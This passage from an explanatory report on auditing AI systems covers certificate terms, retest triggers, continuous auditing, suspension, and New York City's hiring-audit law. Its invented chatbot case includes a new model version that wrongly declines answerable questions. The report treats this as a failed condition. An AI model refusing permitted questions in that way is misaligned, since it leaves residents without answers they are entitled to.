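An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally runs for three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year. The holder must promptly report anything that could affect its management system. ISO's examples include new owners, new key staff and a change of scope, but not a new AI model. An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if the quarterly tests continue, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by the vendor Fin.

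A one-year certificate for a chatbot can be out of date for much of its term. If the vendor replaced the model once during the year, on a random date, the certificate would be out of date for an average of six months. With four replacements on random dates, the certified version would stay in use for about ten weeks on average. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* makes a similar point about security teams, which often rely on documents that describe how an AI system worked months ago.

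A yearly audit still suits things that change slowly, such as staff training and complaint handling. It can also catch a gradual decline that no single change would reveal. The city could therefore keep 12 months as the maximum term of a certificate and let a material change end it sooner.

### Which changes need a new check

AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board lists ten groups of changes that should lead a financial institution to reassess an AI system. They include changes to the model, instructions, data, tools, permissions, memory, human oversight, hosting and users, as well as incidents and new threats. AIUC counts a change as material if it could reasonably alter the system's risks, weaken a safeguard, move the system outside its operating envelope or undermine an earlier audit's conclusion.

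AIUC doesn't specify how much testing each change needs. It generally favors a targeted check over a full one if the institution can show which parts of the system the change did not affect. If a change takes the system outside its envelope, the institution should reconsider its approval before expanding the system's use. The table applies these principles to the invented chatbot.

| What changes | Full audit | Partial retest | Note in the public record |
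|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A different developer's model | A new version from the same developer | A new name for the same version |
| Instructions | A new role, such as filling in applications | A new rule on when to decline a question | A corrected spelling in the greeting |
| Tools | A calculator that tells residents whether they qualify | A new way to search the rulebooks | A link to a map of offices |
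| Permissions | Access to case files | Caseworkers can see a resident's earlier conversations | The vendor removes a permission nobody used |
| Users | Caseworkers start using it to decide applications | The department adds Haitian Creole | 5% more residents use it |
| Human support | The department withdraws the caseworkers | Fewer caseworkers are on duty | A new manager takes over the team |
| Incidents | Residents' messages leak | The chatbot gives a wrong appeal deadline | A filter blocks a wrong answer before anyone sees it |

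The vendor should report every change and let the certifier classify it, because the vendor saves money by calling everything a note. A claim that a change affects only one part of the system needs evidence, and without that evidence the certifier should order the larger check.

Twenty minor edits to the chatbot's instructions could together change its answers more than a new model would, so the city could also require a partial retest after every tenth edit.

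The strongest argument against strict triggers for retesting is that they discourage repairs. If every correction meant weeks of testing, a vendor might leave a known error in place. The vendor should therefore be free to correct a wrong answer or switch off a faulty feature immediately, as long as it reports the change the same day and the auditor tests it afterwards.

### Fixed retests and continuous auditing

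The alternative to testing on fixed dates is to measure the system all the time. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a specification from a European standards organisation, sets out how to do this:

1. The company collects the requirements that apply to its AI system.
2. It turns them into measures and limits that software can read, and specifies how often to check each one.
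3. Software gathers evidence, such as logs and samples of output, and compares the results with the limits.
4. The software reports whether the system still conforms, and the next round of measurements shows whether any repairs worked.

Checks run on a schedule, whenever the company deploys a new model, and after warning signs such as a drop in performance. ETSI also describes a "living certificate", which a certifier's software could renew or revoke as results arrive.

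ETSI illustrates the method with two fictional companies. The first has an assistant that summarises customers' support tickets. A weekly automated scan finds personal details in 0.3% of outputs and log entries, below the 0.5% limit, so the system conforms. The second company's software forecasts sales. An index that measures how far current data have moved from the training data reaches 0.27, above the 0.20 limit. The system's status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)", and the company gets eight days to retrain the model.

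Both examples also show weaknesses of automatic measurement. With a limit of 0.3%, an assistant that wrote 5,000 replies a month could put personal details in 15 of them and still conform. ETSI explains that a limit of zero is often impractical because scanners raise false alarms, but a person could review the flagged replies instead. The sales index measures the forecasts' input data, so it can give an early warning but can't show whether the forecasts are wrong.

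A more serious problem is that ETSI has the audited company define the scope, the measures and the limits. An outside auditor verifies or formally accepts them, then relies on evidence the company supplies. A vendor could therefore set easy limits and meet them all year. For the benefits chatbot, the group that wrote the conditions should set the limits.

Continuous auditing is also expensive to set up. ETSI requires a company to have monitoring equipment, staff who can turn legal requirements into measures, and a named person with the authority to accept or reduce each system's risks. A large vendor could spread this cost over many products, but a small one might not be able to afford it. A standards body could help by writing the measures once and sharing the software.

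The running costs can be similar. The table compares two ways to check the invented chatbot for wrong refusals, assuming caseworkers take three minutes to grade each reply.

| | 1,000 questions every quarter | 100 questions every week |
|---|---|---|
| Grading time in a year | 200 hours | 260 hours |
| Average wait between a new fault and the next test | More than six weeks | Half a week |
| What one test can show | That the chatbot meets the limit | That something has gone badly wrong |
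| Main weakness | Many residents may get wrong answers before the next test | A small decline can go unnoticed for months |

Suppose a faulty update raised the rate of wrong refusals from 2% to 6%. If eligible residents asked 5,000 questions a month, the fault would cause 200 extra wrong refusals a month, or about 300 on average before the next quarterly test. A weekly test that raised an alarm at 6 or more wrong refusals in 100 would have a 91% chance of catching the fault within three tests. If the true rate stayed at 2%, it would raise a false alarm less than once a year on average.

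Frequent testing makes the alarm harder to set, because each test is another chance for a false alarm. A weekly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would have a 93% chance of producing at least one in a year. If each alarm revoked the certificate automatically, buyers would soon ignore revocations. An alarm should therefore lead to a larger test, and a person should decide whether to suspend the certificate. The city could use weekly checks as a warning system and keep a full annual audit.

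### Complaints, incidents and appeals

Residents notice some failures that tests miss. ISO's rules require a certifier to look into complaints about the organisations it certifies, to pass on valid ones, and to consider users' complaints when it renews a certificate. The certifier can also audit at short notice, or without notice, to investigate a complaint.

Residents rarely complain about answers they believe, so caseworkers should record every wrong answer that residents bring to them. AIUC proposes that incident reports cover the source of the failure, its consequences, how long it took to detect, and which safeguard limited the damage. It also wants reports of near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. If a caseworker corrects a wrong appeal deadline a day before it would have mattered, the department learns about the fault without the resident being harmed.

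A vendor should be able to appeal a failed condition or a suspension. Under ISO's rules, the people who handle the appeal can't have carried out the audit or made the decision, and the certifier can't penalise the vendor for appealing. The city should add a rule that a suspension stays in force during the appeal, so that vendors don't appeal just to gain time. It should also let legal aid lawyers and residents challenge a pass, because they are the ones a mistaken pass harms.

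### Suspension and withdrawal

ISO's rules require a certifier to suspend a certificate if, for example, the holder has seriously or persistently failed to meet the requirements or won't allow audits on time. If only one part keeps failing, the certifier removes that part from the scope. Under TUV USA's *Suspension Withdrawal and Changes on Certification*, the certifier suspends a certificate by writing to the client to give the reason, list what the client must do, declare the certificate temporarily invalid and ask the client to remove any reference to it from its website. If the client sends no evidence within six months that it has fixed the problems, the certifier withdraws the certificate.

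Six months may be reasonable for a weakness in a company's paperwork, but it is far too long for a chatbot that keeps answering residents. At 200 extra wrong refusals a month, the chatbot would turn away another 1,200 people in that time. Suspending a certificate doesn't switch anything off, so the city's contract should require the vendor to take the affected part of the service offline the same day.

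The public also needs to know about withdrawals. ANAB, a US accreditation body, publishes a list of certifiers that are no longer accredited, with dates and reasons. This is a good model, but the reasons can be uninformative. Five entries from 2026 give the reason as "Voluntary", two of them because of an acquisition. A certifier might leave voluntarily because it has lost interest in the work or because it expects to fail its next assessment. A register of chatbots should therefore record any failures that were unresolved when the vendor gave up its certificate.

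A standards body can do a fair amount of this without legal powers. It can own the mark and license it to certified vendors by contract, so a vendor that keeps using the mark after its certificate is withdrawn breaks the contract. ISO's rules list several responses to a misused mark, including publishing the offence and going to court. The body can also publish its findings if vendors agreed to this when they applied.

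Buyers and insurers have to supply the rest of the pressure on a vendor. A city can stop paying for a chatbot while its certificate is suspended, and an insurer can raise the vendor's premium or refuse to cover it. If neither checks the register, the vendor loses little more than the right to display a logo. The standards body should therefore notify every known buyer directly. It also has to accept losing the vendor's fees, which the privacy certifier TRUSTe apparently would not do.

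### An invented verdict

Suppose the audit of the invented chatbot ends in February 2027, after a one-month pilot with a few hundred residents. The group has adopted the longer eligibility test, which allows up to 12 wrong refusals in 1,000 questions. The table gives the invented results used to decide each condition.

| Condition | Result | Limit | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about eligibility (English) | 7 wrong refusals in 1,000 | 12 | Yes |
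| Admitting uncertainty | Declined 2 of 50 answerable questions and handled 47 of 50 unanswerable ones correctly | No more than 3, and at least 45 | Yes |
| Reaching a human | 112 of 120 residents reached a caseworker within ten minutes | 90% | Yes |
| No action without consent | No transfers without a recorded yes | 0 | Yes |
| Equal quality across languages | 31 wrong refusals in 1,000 in Spanish | 12 | No |

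An average across languages would have hidden the problem. If a fifth of residents' questions were in Spanish, the combined rate would be just under 12 in 1,000, and the chatbot would have passed.

The certifier considers passing the system conditionally, denying the certificate or restricting it. A conditional pass would let the vendor improve the Spanish answers while residents used them, but Spanish speakers would get more than four times as many wrong refusals as English speakers in the meantime. Denying the certificate would protect Spanish speakers but deprive everyone else of a service that works. The certifier chooses the restriction and issues a certificate for English only on 1 March, with the Spanish result on its first page.

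This verdict is unfair to Spanish speakers unless they get equally good service. The certifier therefore makes the certificate conditional on a phone line with Spanish-speaking caseworkers that meets the same ten-minute limit. The whole certificate also lapses if the chatbot hasn't passed in Spanish by 1 July. Without a deadline, the vendor could keep selling an English-only chatbot indefinitely.

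On 1 May the model's developer releases a new version and announces that it will withdraw the old one on 1 July. The certificate covers only the old version, so the vendor keeps that version in service and gives the auditor a copy of the chatbot that runs on the new one. The certifier orders a partial retest. The auditor repeats every test that depends on the model's answers, in both languages and with new questions, and checks that the chatbot still offers a caseworker when it should. The results on waiting times stand, because a new model doesn't change how many caseworkers are on duty. The auditor uses a hash to confirm that the software that blocks transfers without consent hasn't changed, and tries a few transfers.

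The new version does much better in Spanish, with 9 wrong refusals in 1,000, compared with 8 in English. But it is more cautious and declines 6 of the 50 questions it should be able to answer, twice the limit. The certifier refuses to approve it, and the old version stays in use in English.

The vendor rewrites the instructions so that the chatbot declines less often. This could make it guess more, so the auditor repeats the eligibility questions as well as the ones on uncertainty. On 14 June the chatbot meets all five conditions, and the certifier issues a new certificate that covers both languages and lists the new model and instructions by version. The earlier failures stay in the public record. If the chatbot had not passed by 1 July, the city would have had no approved version left, and the department would have had to switch the chatbot off and send residents to the phone line.

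## Judging whether an audit requirement works: New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires yearly bias audits of software that screens job applicants. It was the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial systems. An employer whose software does very badly in the audit can publish the result and keep using the software. In the invented case, by contrast, a failed test keeps the chatbot from answering Spanish speakers, and a missed deadline takes it offline. Two groups of researchers and the state's auditors have examined how the law works in practice.

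### What the law requires

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which includes the city's rules and guidance, defines such a tool as software that uses machine learning or similar methods to produce a score, ranking or recommendation. The tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The employer must comply with the law even if a vendor built the tool.

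An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the audit's date, the source of the data and the results for each group. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice has to explain how to request a different kind of assessment, but the employer doesn't have to grant the request.

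New York City bars people from auditing a tool if they helped develop or use it, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor still chooses the auditor, as Gujarat's factories once did, and doesn't need the city's approval.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. At the top rate, a year of unlawful use of one tool would cost about $547,000.

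These penalties apply to employers that skip the audit, the summary or the notice. According to the city's guidance, the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results" of an audit. Laws against discrimination still apply, but other agencies enforce them.

### How the impact ratio works

The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. The city's rules illustrate it with a tool that screens résumés. These are four of the seven racial and ethnic groups in the example:

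| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 43.9% | 0.85 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

For Black applicants, the calculation is:

(170 ÷ 390) ÷ (412 ÷ 797) = 0.436 ÷ 0.517 ≈ 0.84

Auditors calculate the ratio separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

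US agencies that enforce discrimination law generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method may be harming a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 doesn't adopt it. In another of the city's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" places 3 of 12 Asian women above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, which gives the women a ratio of 0.33. Under Local Law 144, an employer could post that result and keep using the tool.

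### What the ratio misses

A tool that picked applicants at random would be useless for finding good employees, but its impact ratios would be close to 1 in a large sample. The ratio does not measure whether a tool's choices relate to the job, so it has poor construct validity as a measure of fair hiring.

The required audit also leaves out age, disability and pregnancy. A tool could reject every applicant over 50 and still have a ratio of 1.00 for every group the law covers, if the older applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the younger ones.

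For tools that give scores, comparing how many men and women score above the median can miss disparities among the applicants an employer selects. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

One person can change the result for a small group. In the city's résumé example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise the ratio to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so they could leave it out for these women. This avoids misleading figures but gives the smallest groups the least protection. Auditors must still publish the group's number of applicants and selection rate.

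Missing data can matter even more. The same example mentions 250 applicants whose race or sex is unknown, and the ratios exclude them. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected every one, the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If the tool selected them all, it would rise to 1.27. These cases are extreme, but even if only 38 of the 250 were Black, about the same share as among the other applicants, the ratio could be as low as 0.77.

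### Counting the employers that posted audits

A few months after enforcement began, researchers at Cornell University tried to find out how many employers were complying. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

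A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may be unaware of the law or still looking for an auditor. It may have an audit that it chose not to post, or one that it posted where the students didn't look. It may also have emailed its notices to applicants. Some of these explanations involve a violation and others don't, and an outsider can't tell which applies. The researchers call this "null compliance".

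They also emailed the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Two supplied audits that the students had missed, and one said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York.

The published audits probably have better results than average. At least 96% of their 386 impact ratios were above 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. An employer's lawyers may advise this, because a low ratio could become evidence in a discrimination suit that costs far more than the city's penalties.

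The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell students, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. It also dates from the law's first months, when some employers may still have been working to comply.

### Reading the published audits

A team from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three universities later spent hundreds of hours over 18 months collecting every audit it could find. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes the 44 reports they found, which contain 116 audits, each of one tool for one kind of job. The reports covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry survey found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. This gap suggests that some employers are breaking the law but doesn't prove it, because much of that software may fall outside the law.

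In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the Cornell finding that nearly all ratios were higher, because one audit can contain 23 ratios. If 3% of ratios were low and were spread randomly across audits, about half of the audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one low ratio. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone.

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if all these applicants belonged to the group in question and the tool had rejected them. They tested each group separately, so these extreme cases couldn't all be true at once. When they assumed instead that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure dropped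 to 28%. The second figure is more realistic, but it is still high enough that readers shouldn't assume a ratio reported as above 0.8 is really above it.

Some audits contained no information about real applicants. The rules allow invented test data when there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. An audit based on random scores will usually produce reassuring ratios, however the tool treats real applicants.

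Real records could also mislead. The rules let employers that use the same tool pool their data, so a company's posted audit may mostly describe other companies' applicants. Several reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, all by the audit firm DCI Consulting Group, appeared to repeat the same results under different employers' names. A job seeker would have no way of knowing how much of an audit concerned the employer they were applying to.

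The audits were also hard to track over time. Of 25 reports from 2023, the researchers could match only 13 with a report from 2024. Some employers may have stopped using the tool, but others replaced the old report with a new one at the same web address. One auditor marked tools as "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

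### Checking the city's enforcement

The third evaluation, published in December 2025, was a review of the enforcing agency, DCWP, by the New York State Comptroller, a separate office from the city comptroller that audited MyCity. It covered DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

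DCWP relied mainly on complaints, so the state auditors tried to make some by calling 311 about hiring tools, but 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, as Timko and Schmidt recount in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

DCWP had also examined 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and methods, and whether the companies had posted the results properly. DCWP's staff had not used the agency's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

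The state's figure counts potential violations that no tribunal has confirmed, and one company could account for several. Even so, the gap between 17 and 1 is too large to be explained by a few close calls. The 32 companies also came from lists that the Cornell researchers and the ACLU had published of employers that had posted something, so the sample left out employers that had posted nothing.

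DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first point is weak, because an agency that waits for complaints and doesn't receive most of them would see little evidence even if non-compliance were widespread. DCWP accepted 10 of the state's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly, train staff and review audits more thoroughly. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding unreported violations, or commit to investigating all the potential violations the state had found.

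Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, reports the same counts.

### What the city has done since

DCWP has become more aggressive under Sam Levine, who has been commissioner since early 2026 and previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and that automated decisions are among its priorities. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's report on an October 2026 City Council hearing, *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

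These changes could address the shortage of staff and expertise, but they don't yet show that the hiring law is working. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study, they knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144. The city could show whether the law is working by publishing how many employers it has checked, how many were violating the law, and what they paid in penalties.

### Four causes with different remedies

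Better enforcement would fix only part of the problem. The evaluations point to four causes, and each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | How it weakens the law | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decide whether they are covered | A company concludes that its tool is exempt and posts nothing | Employers register every screening tool and give reasons for any exemption |
| The measure is narrow | A tool that rejects older applicants reports perfect ratios | Auditors test accuracy, age and disability, and use the employer's real cut-off |
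| Data are missing | The unknown applicants could change the result | Auditors publish a range for each ratio and show how the tool treated the unknown group |
| Enforcement depends on complaints | Rejected applicants don't know that software screened them | The agency checks a random sample of employers, including those that posted nothing |

The definition probably weakens the law most, because it determines whether the rest of the law applies. Suppose two companies use the same software to score applicants. One gives the score 60% of the weight and an interview 40%, so the law covers it. The other weights them equally and may be exempt, even though a low score could ruin an applicant's chances at either company. An inspector could not tell which company the law covers without knowing how their recruiters make decisions.

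Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register a compliant audit with the agency before using a covered tool. That would create a central public record, but a company that considered itself exempt could still stay off it. Requiring exempt companies to register too would close this gap, but would add paperwork for employers whose tools do very little.

Missing data is harder to fix by law. Applicants can reasonably decline to give their race, and the city bans auditors from guessing it. Guesses based on names would fill the gaps but introduce errors. Publishing the selection rate for applicants of unknown race would narrow the range of possible impact ratios without requiring applicants to disclose more.

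Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law. In its guidance, the city asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, but someone who never received the required notice is unlikely to know either.

### The case for the law

Supporters can fairly point out that most of the evidence against Local Law 144 exists because of the law itself. Without its posting requirement, Gerchick and colleagues could not have collected 116 audits, published the data for others to use, or shown how much missing demographic data matters. The law also created paid work for auditors, including the eleven firms in the study, and later lawmakers have learned from those firms' mistakes what to specify.

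The law's lack of a pass mark can also be defended. If a ratio below 0.8 made a tool illegal, employers would have even more reason to claim an exemption or look for a lenient auditor. A low ratio can also occur by chance in a small group, so an automatic ban would sometimes remove a fair tool. Publishing results before setting limits is sensible in a new field.

But the order only makes sense if the published results are reliable enough to base limits on, and employers could avoid publishing bad ones. The growth of an audit market is also weak evidence, since the market can grow through auditors selling easy audits. The law has been useful for learning about AI audits, but there is little evidence so far that it has protected job applicants. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot tell whether it has reduced discrimination or increased it.

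### Signs that an audit scheme is failing

Other cities and standards bodies can look for the same problems in their own schemes without waiting two years for an outside review.

- Nobody knows how many systems should have had an audit. Without that number, a regulator can't calculate a compliance rate, and 18 posted audits could be nearly all of them or very few.
- The organisations under audit decide whether the rules apply and don't have to record why. New York has a similar problem with its own agencies. City & State (2026) reported in August that a state audit had criticised the city for relying on them to self-report the AI tools they use.
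- A very bad result has no consequences. Someone should be able to name the score at which a system would have to change or stop.
- Published results look much better than what auditors describe in private. This suggests that organisations are hiding the bad ones.
- The missing data could reverse the verdict. If the auditor of the invented chatbot couldn't grade a fifth of the Spanish conversations, a pass based on the rest would mean little.
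- Complaints are rare, and the regulator takes this as good news. A few test complaints would show whether real ones can get through.
- A second team finds far more faults in the same files. Yearly backchecks like Gujarat's would reveal this early, and the regulator should publish both teams' counts.
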